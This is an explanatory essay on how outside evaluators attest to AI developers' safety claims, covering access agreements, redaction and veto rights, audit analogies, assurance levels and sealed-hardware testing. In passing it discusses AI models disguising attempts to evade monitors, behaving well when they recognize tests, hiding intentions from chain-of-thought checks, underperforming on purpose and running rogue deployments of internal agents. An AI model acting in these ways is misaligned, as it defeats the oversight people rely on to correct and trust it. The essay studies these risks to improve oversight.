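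Apollo Research's approach has some merit even if Cotra is right about the science. A developer that expects an evaluator to try to falsify its claims has to state them precisely, and precision is part of what Cotra finds missing. However, the developer may choose claims that are easy to confirm and leave out the awkward ones. Brundage and colleagues try to guard against this by letting auditors define their own measures and criteria.

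Few agreed criteria exist. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Some criteria may exist but not be public. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents about the government's voluntary framework for testing AI. The office had reached an agreement in September with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under freedom of information law. If an attester announced that a model had met criteria in such documents, readers would not know what the model had done to meet them.

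The other disagreement is about how much readers should have to trust an evaluator. Cotra wants them to have to trust only its honesty. Brundage and colleagues are more willing to ask for trust in its judgment too, provided that the auditors are independent and expert and that someone checks their work. How much this matters depends on the claim. Two honest, competent people who count the same log entries should get the same total, so a reader who trusts their honesty can accept the count. But the same two people can give very different estimates of the chance that a model has hidden goals.

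### A sorting procedure

Before the work starts, a developer and an attester should use the following questions, which come from these disagreements, to decide what to attest and what to publish.

1. What finding would show that the claim is false? If nobody can name one, the developer should rewrite the claim or break it into smaller ones.
2. Are the criteria public, and did someone fix them before the results came in? An attester can apply secret criteria, but readers won't know what it means to meet them.
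3. Would two honest and competent attesters reach the same conclusion from the same evidence? If they would, most of the evidence can stay private. If they might not, readers need enough of it to form their own view.
4. Which pieces of evidence would do harm if the developer published them, and whom would they harm? The developer should go through them one by one and publish the rest.
5. Does the conclusion depend both on disputed judgment and on evidence that has to stay secret? If so, the attester should attest the narrower facts beneath it and offer the overall conclusion as an opinion.

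### A claim that a company ran a stated test

Suppose a developer says that before release it tested whether its model would help with cyberattacks, and that the model helped in 4% of trials. If the company's records are genuine, an attester can use them to settle nearly all of this, including whether the company tested the model it later released and did so on the date it gave. The logs and most of the test questions can stay private. Publishing the questions might give attackers ideas, and future models might memorize them if they appeared in training data.

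The attester also has to find out how many times the company ran the test. The company might have run it five times with slightly different instructions, found that the model helped in 4%, 6%, 9%, 15% and 21% of trials, and published only the 4% result. The average is 11%, so an attestation that covered only the published run would be true but would mislead almost everyone who read it.

Confirming that a test took place does not show that it was a good test. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built. The same article warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it, and that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game. The developer therefore has to publish enough for outsiders to criticize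 the test. They need to know at least:

- what the test was meant to measure, with a few sample questions;
- how the company scored the answers;
- which tools the model could use, and how many attempts it had;
- whether the company had switched the model's safeguards off;
- how many runs there were, and how the company chose which to report.

Little of this would help an attacker or a competitor, so a developer that refuses to publish it should have to explain why.

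### A claim that a safeguard meets a numerical threshold

Suppose the developer says that its monitoring system catches at least 95% of attempts by a model to get around the company's controls. The attester plants 200 simulated attempts and the system catches 194, or 97%. With only 200 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 94% to 99%, so the system could be slightly below the threshold. If the attester plants 1,000 attempts and the system catches 970, the interval narrows to about 96% to 98%, and the attester can say with some confidence that the system meets the threshold for attempts like these.

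Deciding which attempts count as "like these" takes judgment. Of the 1,000 attempts, 900 might have been simple, with the system catching 891 of them (99%), and the other 100 might have been well disguised, with the system catching 79. A capable model trying to avoid detection would presumably disguise its attempts, so the relevant rate may be 79%, even though 97% is the correct average.

An attester can vouch for the counts, the identity of the system tested, and whether the result met the threshold. The developer or the attester should publish the threshold, the results for each kind of attempt, a description of who designed the attempts, and a definition of "caught". The definition matters because catching an attempt within a minute is worth more than finding it in the logs a week later. The details of the attempts can remain secret, since they amount to instructions for evading the monitor.

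Readers also need to know how close the result was to the threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An attester who confirmed only that the central estimate was below two would have been right but would have left readers with the wrong impression. If the exact figure is commercially sensitive, the attester can at least say whether it is near the threshold.

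Thresholds can change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. An attestation should therefore identify the version of the threshold it used, and readers should be able to see the previous version.

An attester can confirm that a monitor meets a threshold, such as catching 95% of attempts, without showing that the threshold is strict enough. Catching 95% may be adequate if attempts are very rare, but if a model makes 1,000 attempts, about 50 will get through. The developer therefore has to defend its choice of 95% in public.

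### A claim that catastrophic risk is low

An attester is least able to settle the claim that readers care about most. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report supports its overall assessment with eight main claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", which roughly means seriously harmful tendencies that run through their behaviour and that Anthropic has failed to notice. The four arguments for this claim draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to be adversarial, these models' own training, and tests of their alignment. Anthropic concludes from two of these arguments that such misalignment is "unlikely", and from the other two only that it is "somewhat unlikely".

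Whether four arguments of this strength add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. If the odds that a model has a hidden problem of this kind start out even, and each argument cuts them by a factor of three, one argument lowers the probability from 50% to 25%. Four independent arguments cut the odds by a factor of 81, which lowers the probability to about 1%. But if all four would fail for the same reason, the other three add little to the first, and the probability stays near 25%.

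If models can recognize tests and behave well during them, that weakens both the argument from earlier models' clean record and the argument from current models' good test results. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may be aware of being tested more often than it believes. An attester can confirm every test result in the report and still have to judge how far the two arguments overlap, because the company's records don't settle that question.

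For a claim like this, an attester can confirm that the reported facts are correct and that the developer has not left out contrary evidence. How much it can confirm depends on its access. Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed this section using only Anthropic's internal report, could assess the reasoning but had no underlying records to check. An attester can also give its own estimate of the risk, which is useful, but it is an expert opinion and other experts may disagree.

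Readers need the argument itself, the main results behind each step, and the attester's reasons, including what would change its mind. METR's review of the February 2026 report shows how much a verdict alone can leave out. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. METR was persuaded by evidence that emerged after Anthropic had released the model, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The summary "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would have been true, but it would have suggested that Anthropic had made its case. Because METR published its reasons, readers can ask how much the absence of public reports proves and whether Anthropic had sufficient grounds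 for its conclusion in February.

Commercial secrecy is hardest to accept as a reason for withholding evidence about training. One of the four arguments in the August report depends on how Anthropic trained its models, and Anthropic says it can't fully share that information. The company may have good reasons to keep its methods from rivals. But if it keeps them secret, an attester can at most confirm narrower facts about the training, such as whether the company rewarded models for what they wrote in their reasoning, and give an opinion about the rest. A developer that wants outsiders to accept more than that has to publish more of the evidence.

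## Agreeing who pays, who has access and who controls publication

Before an attester sees confidential evidence, it signs an agreement with the developer about what it may look at and what it may tell the public. These agreements vary widely, even between the same two organizations. In the autumn of 2026, METR published work on Anthropic under three sets of terms. Anthropic could block publication under one, edit the text under another, and only remove confidential information under the third. Readers who recognize METR's name still have to check which terms applied.

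### Who appoints the attester

Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a committee of independent board members, rather than management, hires a listed company's auditor, sets the fee and oversees the work. AI developers generally choose their own attesters.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of AI models) for a first round of assessments inside OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of all four organizations, but they are not equally independent of OpenAI. He cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract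 work.

A developer that appoints the attester usually also has a large say in what the attester examines. OpenAI plans for METR's first alignment assessment to cover a single training run, the company's largest so far to use reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results). METR sets its own priorities within that run. The largest run is a sensible choice, but METR won't learn from it whether something went wrong in a smaller one.

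If a developer appoints several attesters, choosing a lenient one matters less. More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. They want each developer to bring in several evaluators with different expertise, and to let those evaluators say publicly where they disagree with one another or with company staff. Many signatories run or work for evaluators and would gain from such a rule, though it could still be a good one.

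A developer could also take the choice of reviewers away from its executives. According to Signal and Syntax, a news-summary site, Anthropic updated its safety policy in April 2026 to give its independent governance body a bigger role in external review. The site listed how reviewers would be selected among the things still to watch.

### Who pays

METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release under an unpaid agreement. According to METR's *Updates*, its donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But METR still uses resources from AI companies that it would struggle to get elsewhere. It says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens, the units of text by which companies meter model use. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a dispute with a developer over one evaluation could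 also disrupt its other work.

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better, but says that neither exists yet. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years.

Accenture is also an Anthropic customer, with the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. One condition in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, published the day Anthropic announced the partnership, is that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they evaluate. Accenture doesn't appear to meet this condition. Anthropic's own criteria, published a month later, are that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

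Accenture as a whole probably passes the test of financial dependence. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be a small part of its income, which is in the tens of billions. But it could be a lot of money for Faculty, the specialist AI business within Accenture that will lead the work. Anthropic also describes Accenture as helping businesses and governments deploy AI. A customer has good reason to want to know about a model's faults, but a firm that earns fees from deploying AI has less reason to want everyone else to know about them.

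The Forum's signatories would also forbid any payment that depends on the evaluator's findings, and they want funding to continue after an unflattering report. A paid attester can get most of this from its contract if the parties fix the whole fee before the work starts and the developer owes it on delivery of the report, whatever the conclusion. It is harder for a contract to remove the attester's incentive to please the developer in the hope of future work.

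### What access the attester gets

For the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, METR could send requests to the model through an API for ten business days and could read the model's reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR relied mainly on this information and its own earlier research, and used its tests as a supplement.

This kind of access supports only modest conclusions. METR had the same ten days with Claude Opus 5.5 and warned that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies (METR, 2026). It also did not try to assess the model's alignment.

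Ten days with a model may not be enough to find rare dangerous behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one task out of 10,000. An attester that gets through 3,000 tasks in ten days has about a 26% chance of seeing this at least once. If the developer's staff have already given the model a million tasks and kept the logs, the logs should contain about 100 examples. An attester may therefore learn more from a week with the logs than from a month with the model, provided it knows what to search for.

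Testers who work on a company's internal systems can also find faults that tests through an API would miss. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, with similar results.

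In September 2026 the heads of several leading developers promised outsiders much deeper access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a proposal from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends starting with how companies monitor their internal agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and how well aligned the models are. It also recommends running the assessments continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

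OpenAI's first round is more limited. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI gives its assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz is glad the work is happening at all, but he thinks this falls short of the pledge that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made on 12 September to give evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI can reply that employees don't see everything either. A more useful standard, from the Forum's letter, is the access of the senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments for the company.

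Since phrases such as "employee-like" have no fixed meaning, the agreement should spell out:

- which models and versions the attester can test, and whether it can switch off their safeguards;
- which records it can search for itself, and which it has to ask staff to fetch;
- whether it can interview staff without a manager present;
- how much time and computing power it gets;
- whether it can publish a list of the requests that the company refused.

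A list of refusals would be a minor burden for a developer that had refused little. Without such a list, an attester can get used to a restriction and forget to mention it.

Access is also of limited use if the company doesn't act on the results. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about developing new models. An agreement can't guarantee this influence, but it can require the company to answer each finding in writing by a set date.

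### Who may edit, redact or veto

If a developer can only comment on a draft, the attester can ignore the comments. A right of redaction lets the developer remove information, a right to edit lets it change the wording, and a veto lets it stop publication. The table compares the powers that companies held over METR's work in 2026.

| METR's work | What METR could examine | The developer's power over the text | What METR told readers |
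|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May | The best internal models of four companies, their raw reasoning, and other non-public information | Could withhold or redact non-public information and leave silently, but could not approve or reject the report | Which redactions mattered most, in METR's judgment |
| Mythos 5.1 summary, September | API access for ten business days, benchmark scores, a questionnaire and one interview | Could edit the text before METR signed it off | That Anthropic had been free to edit |
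| Misalignment review, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto the review or redact any part | That Anthropic redacted nothing and METR changed no conclusions |
| Review under the October principles, November | Anthropic's private risk report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted, and whether findings depended on the redacted material |

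Editing is the power whose effects are hardest to detect. METR drafted the Mythos 5.1 summary, Anthropic could then change it, and METR approved the final version for Anthropic's system card. METR's approval means it accepts every sentence, but a reader still can't tell whether Anthropic softened or removed anything.

A veto is a more drastic power, but a published review may show no trace of it. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes to their misalignment review in response to Anthropic's comments, and Anthropic made no redactions, so readers of that review lost very little. The danger is that other reviews never appear. If METR had written ten reviews under those terms and Anthropic had blocked the two harshest, METR could have truthfully stated in each of the other eight that Anthropic had removed nothing.

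METR published new principles in mid-October 2026. When it first applied them, to a review of Anthropic, METR explained that the developer can redact any non-public information, but METR can disclose whether the developer did so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was removed. Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access at about the same time. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto the team's conclusions.

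Removing the veto helps readers, but the right to redact "any non-public information" is still very broad. It covers nearly everything an attester learns inside a company, and Anthropic used it in November to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter would allow redaction only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Intellectual property is also a broad category. The time limit might achieve more than the list of interests, because a training method that gives a company an advantage today may be common knowledge in two years, and the attester could then publish what it had held back.

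Evaluations published after new principles are adopted can still follow older terms. On 9 November METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic had again been free to edit the summary. METR had made the observations in September and referred readers to its newer and much better-informed assessment. The misalignment review also appeared after the October principles but followed earlier terms, because METR's reviewers had already started work. The reviewers expect different terms in future. Readers should therefore look for the terms in each document rather than infer them from its date.

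Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, as Mowshowitz quotes it, is more precise about the grounds for redaction. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

Another clause bars Apollo from publishing what staff say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from misheard or mistaken remarks, but it also gives the company a say over what staff are best placed to reveal, such as that somebody skipped a test to meet a deadline. The clause is tolerable because Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

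An attester's own rules can further limit what the public learns. METR tells its staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. They can make specific points that public information supports, and they leave sweeping judgments to official communications. Any organization that handles other people's secrets needs a rule like this. But it means that METR's official reports are almost the only way its inside knowledge can reach the public, and whatever a company removes from them will probably not come out in an interview.

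### What happens if the developer withdraws

Each company in the *Frontier Risk Report* could leave at any point until it approved the release of non-public information about itself. METR called this a right to "exit silently". Four companies appear in the report, and readers cannot tell whether another started and dropped out.

The right to withdraw is most useful to a company with something to hide. METR gave each participant a private report before asking what it could disclose. If six companies had joined and the two with serious weaknesses had left after reading their private reports, the public would have seen four companies without serious weaknesses and might have taken them to be typical of the industry. Allowing withdrawal may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part in a first attempt.

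When a listed American company changes auditor, it has four business days to tell the public whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and it must disclose any recent disagreements between them over the accounts. The auditor then writes a public letter saying whether it agrees with the company's version. AI developers and attesters could adopt most of this. They could announce each assessment when it begins, with an expected publication date, and agree that either side may announce that the assessment has ended early and why. None of this would reveal confidential evidence.

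The agreement also has to specify whom the attester should tell if it finds something urgent partway through. GovAI recommends clear escalation procedures, and the Forum's signatories want evaluators to be able to speak to a company's board promptly and directly. That way, the warning reaches someone who can act on it even if the company then withdraws.

### What METR conceded to keep good relations

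METR has said that its need for strong working relationships with AI companies affected the *Frontier Risk Report*. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. Companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mention each removal because it did not think them highly relevant to its conclusions. It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

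Some of this is ordinary caution, since an attester shouldn't publish claims it can't defend. The missing comparisons are a clearer loss, because a customer or regulator would want to know which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards. The more serious problem is that METR had to judge what was relevant while hoping the same companies would cooperate again.

METR stands by its conclusions. It found that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. METR therefore reported unfavorable findings despite the pressure, but nobody outside can tell how much harsher its report would have been if it had never needed the companies again.

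More donations won't solve this, because donors can't give METR access to an unreleased model. The Forum's letter calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding, but a company could still quietly choose another evaluator next time. A commitment to several years of access, which the developer could not end because of a finding, would come closer to solving the problem.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

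An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that terms like these change what auditors report. The state required certain plants to have private auditors measure their pollution and report to the regulator, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative, conducted with the regulator. The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of about equal size and left one group under the old system.

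In the other group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central fund paid them a fixed fee. Technicians then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants, a check known as back-checking. In the second year the auditors could also earn a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, they were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. In response, plants cut their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors can't be the whole explanation. But the researchers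 changed the rules together, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

Central payment would be the easiest of these rules to transfer to AI. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their spending on computing power, and the fund could hire the attesters. This is close to the pooled funding that Anthropic says it would prefer, and it doesn't require many attesters.

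Random assignment requires more qualified evaluators than AI has. Gujarat had many firms that could measure chimney smoke. If only three or four organizations can competently assess a frontier model, a lottery among them changes little and might assign biology specialists to look for hidden goals. A fund or regulator could instead choose the most suitable evaluator and replace it after a fixed number of years. Rotation would keep an evaluator from growing too close to one company, although with so few available, the same ones would soon return.

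Back-checks need only a second competent team. Suppose an attester reports 100 separate checks of a developer's records and gets five wrong, through carelessness or leniency. A second team that repeats 20 of the checks, chosen at random, has about a 68% chance of including at least one of the five. Most of the benefit comes from the first attester knowing this in advance. The method suits facts such as test scores and log entries better than judgments about risk. The Gujarat auditors also reported to a regulator that could punish the plants, which probably explains why pollution fell. An attester whose report goes only to the public relies on customers, journalists and politicians to react.

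### What developers have pledged and what the law requires

Most outside assessment of AI developers depends on the developers' promises. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its November agreements as a way of honouring the Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. But working with an evaluator does not commit a company to having the findings published, so readers depend on separate commitments for that, such as Anthropic's statement that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

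Legislators have mostly required developers to disclose outside assessment and have been slower to require the assessment itself. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish how far third parties took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but a developer can comply by reporting that none did. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which commits them to use independent external evaluators. The code makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for cases where a company can't find a qualified evaluator. Signatories send the full results to the EU's AI Office, and the public may get no more than a summary.

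## Checking evidence that the developer controls

The developer produced most of the evidence, however much access an attester negotiates. Suppose a developer says it never penalized its model for writing about bad intentions in its chain of thought. The claim matters because a penalized model might keep the intentions and stop writing them down. The table lists several ways an attester can check the claim, starting with those that depend most on the developer's word.

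| Source of evidence | What the attester could learn | What it would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers | The company's official position | That whoever wrote the answers was honest and well informed |
| Interviews | What employees remember, including details nobody wrote down | That they know the facts and feel free to share them |
| Documents the company selects | What the training team planned and reported at the time | That the company didn't leave out the awkward documents |
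| Raw records the attester searches | What the training software rewarded and penalized | That the records are complete and unaltered |
| The attester's own tests | Whether the model's written reasoning matches its behaviour | That the company supplied the right model, and that the model doesn't behave differently when it recognizes a test |
| Computation with a hardware or cryptographic proof | That a particular program, run on particular data, gave a particular result | The chip maker or the proof system, and whoever chose the program and data |

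A more independent source can be less informative. Tests of a finished model reveal little about how the developer trained it. An engineer who worked on the training could quickly explain it, but the attester would need to be sure the engineer was telling the truth.

### Written representations in auditing

Financial auditors also rely on managers' word, and rules govern how far they can. Before signing an opinion, they obtain a letter of written representations from managers. Under *ISA (UK and Ireland) 580* (2009), which Britain's audit regulator, the FRC, adapted from an international standard, managers must confirm that they prepared the accounts properly, recorded every transaction and gave the auditor all the relevant information they had agreed to provide.

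The auditor has to ask managers whether they have handed over all of that information because no other evidence can fully establish that they have. Putting the request in writing may also make managers think harder about their answer, and a refusal may alert the auditor to a problem.

The standard treats these letters as necessary but never sufficient evidence on their own. IAASA (2022) keeps the same wording in the Irish version. Even a reliable letter does not reduce the other work the auditor must do. Managers who would falsify accounts would probably also sign a false letter, so the letter protects investors least in cases of fraud, when they most need protection. An older American standard from the PCAOB likewise describes managers' representations as "not a substitute" for audit procedures. Some auditors still rely on them too heavily. According to the SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility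 for Fraud Detection*, inspectors have criticized auditors who responded to a risk of fraud only by making inquiries.

If a representation from managers conflicts with other evidence, the auditor has to investigate. If the conflict remains, the auditor has to reconsider whether to trust the managers on other matters. Under current PCAOB rules, managers who refuse to provide written representations limit the scope of the audit, and the auditor can't issue a clean opinion.

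Statements about intentions are especially hard to check. How a company should value an investment can depend on what its managers plan to do with it, and the auditor may have no direct evidence of those plans except what the managers say. The FRC suggests checking whether the managers carried out their earlier plans and are able to carry out this one. An AI attester could apply both tests to a developer's promise to keep a safeguard in place.

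### METR's assurance checklist

METR uses a similar device, which it calls an assurance checklist. It first used one in its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. The public version of the evaluation left out some details and specific language from the checklist. METR's Lucas Sato said in an online comment that none of the redactions affected the conclusions.

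METR used a checklist again for its October 2025 review of Anthropic, when it could publish the items but not the answers. Three of the items show how much depended on the answers:

- Anthropic had not trained or modified the model in a way that would silently reduce abilities relevant to its thresholds for autonomy and AI research. If it had, low scores on tests of those abilities might not reflect what the model could do.
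- The model had not received negative rewards directly on its chain of thought for reasoning about scheming, deception and other misbehaviour. If it had, innocent-looking reasoning would be weak evidence of innocent goals.
- METR had enough access and information to get performance from the model comparable to the best Anthropic had seen internally. If it did not, METR's tests would underestimate the model.

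METR also asked Anthropic to confirm that it was not withholding anything else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's abilities could be. Only the company knows what it has not shown, which is why auditors also ask managers for this kind of confirmation.

METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, so that they had a chance to notice any errors. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system, and METR could contact these volunteers and other employees privately. By the time it published the review, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account broadly matched the answers.

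One interview is a weak check. If one in ten relevant employees knew that an answer was false and would say so when asked, interviewing one at random would have a 10% chance of exposing it, and interviewing twenty would have a chance of about 88%. Volunteers are not a random sample, although an employee with a complaint might be unusually keen to volunteer.

Asking follow-up questions was more effective. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report.

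Evaluators still use written answers from developers. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied updated answers to key claims from an earlier questionnaire. Attesters could make such answers more useful by adopting two audit practices. Auditors request a representation letter from people who are responsible for the accounts and know the facts, often the chief executive and the finance chief. They also require the letter to be dated as close as practicable to their own report, and never after it. The date probably matters more for AI, because the developer may have changed the model after answering.

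An attester that can't publish the answers can still publish how it checked them. For example, it might report that it asked about 12 assumptions, checked four against records and three in interviews, and accepted the other five without checking them. This would show readers how much of the conclusion rested on the company's word without revealing any secrets.

### What good faith covers

When METR announced its October 2025 review, it said that for many claims it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith. It also said that its practices at the time would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review.

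A developer could mislead such a review without forging anything. It could answer accurately about the final training run and leave out an earlier one, or share some accurate documents and withhold others. METR's questions about training pressure worked because Anthropic was willing to look again. METR attributed the original answer to miscommunication inside the company. A dishonest company could have repeated its first answer, and METR might have had no evidence to contradict it, since it listed no training logs among the material it had received.

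This kind of review is better at catching mistakes and overconfidence than fraud. It is still useful, because honest mistakes are probably more common. But the assumption that the developer is acting in good faith becomes harder to defend as the stakes rise. A company has little reason to give misleading answers about a model that everyone agrees is too weak to be very dangerous, but much more reason to do so if a candid answer would delay its most profitable product by six months.

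### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues based their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) on how much an auditor has to take on trust. The table summarizes the levels, with readiness estimates from January 2026.

| Level | What it requires | What it can detect | What it can miss | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; API access to several versions of a model; written representations and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice | Now |
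| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; some access to the model's internals; samples of training logs; interviews across the company | Negligence; favourable results picked from a larger set | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | By mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring systems or involves several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
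| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams; unannounced inspections; verified hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading detection | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-2, auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. For example, they repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one the company deployed. They still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the areas they sampled are typical, so even AAL-2 would not remove the limitation METR described.

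METR's October 2025 review falls between the two lowest levels. METR had access to the unredacted risk report, which goes beyond AAL-1, but it interviewed only one employee about the checklist and relied on some answers it couldn't verify. Its ten-day evaluations in the autumn of 2026 look like AAL-1. Employee-like access could support AAL-2 if evaluators use it to check the company's claims against original records.

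The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are much more ambitious. An AAL-3 audit would satisfy most people, but Brundage and colleagues think that someone who expected the company to cheat whenever it could would still not rely on it when the stakes were very high. They designed AAL-4 partly for agreements between rival countries, such as the United States and China.

They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. Even that is far less than Anthropic plans to spend on embedded evaluation, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the largest developers. The obstacles to the higher levels are technical and organizational. Auditors would need records that a company can't secretly alter and a way to confirm which programs its computers have run.

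### Running a test in sealed hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that even the computer's owner can't normally read or change. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the software it loaded. Engineers also call this statement an attestation, but it covers only what the machine ran and involves no judgment about safety.

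Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to let an attester test a model without seeing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and without showing the developer the test. The procedure works as follows:

1. The attester and a regulator agree on the test code and the test questions.
2. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a record of both, which the attester and the developer check.
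3. The developer encrypts the model, the attester encrypts the test, and each sends its part to the enclave.
4. The enclave computes a hash of each part. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file.
5. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall result. The chip signs a record that ties this result to the hashes, and the enclave publishes the record in a public log.
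6. When a customer later uses the model in an enclave, the enclave compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. The customer gets a signed record with each reply.

This would suit a government institute with classified questions about weapons. The institute would not have to show the questions to the developer, and the developer would not have to hand over its model. Keeping the questions secret would also prevent the developer from training its model to answer them.

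The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service and tested it with a compressed version of Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters. In their summary they put its cost at 2.2 times that of ordinary processors (CPUs) and 21.7 times that of graphics chips (GPUs), which normally run AI models. In their detailed prices, however, processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a plain CPU and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, and the 21.7 figure in the summary is actually the ratio between the plain CPU and the GPU. At the measured speeds, 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and about eight minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on suitable GPUs to bring the overhead down to about five times.

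Compression creates another difficulty, because the enclave can prove that a compressed model came from the original but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, while the uncompressed model on the GPU answered 58.9% correctly. Different settings may explain part of the gap, but an attester would want to know how far a safety result for one version applies to the other.

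Enclaves replace trust in the developer with trust in the hardware maker. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Running the same test on hardware from several makers would let readers choose which maker to trust, but it would increase the risk of leaking the model or the test, because a flaw in any one of the enclaves could expose either.
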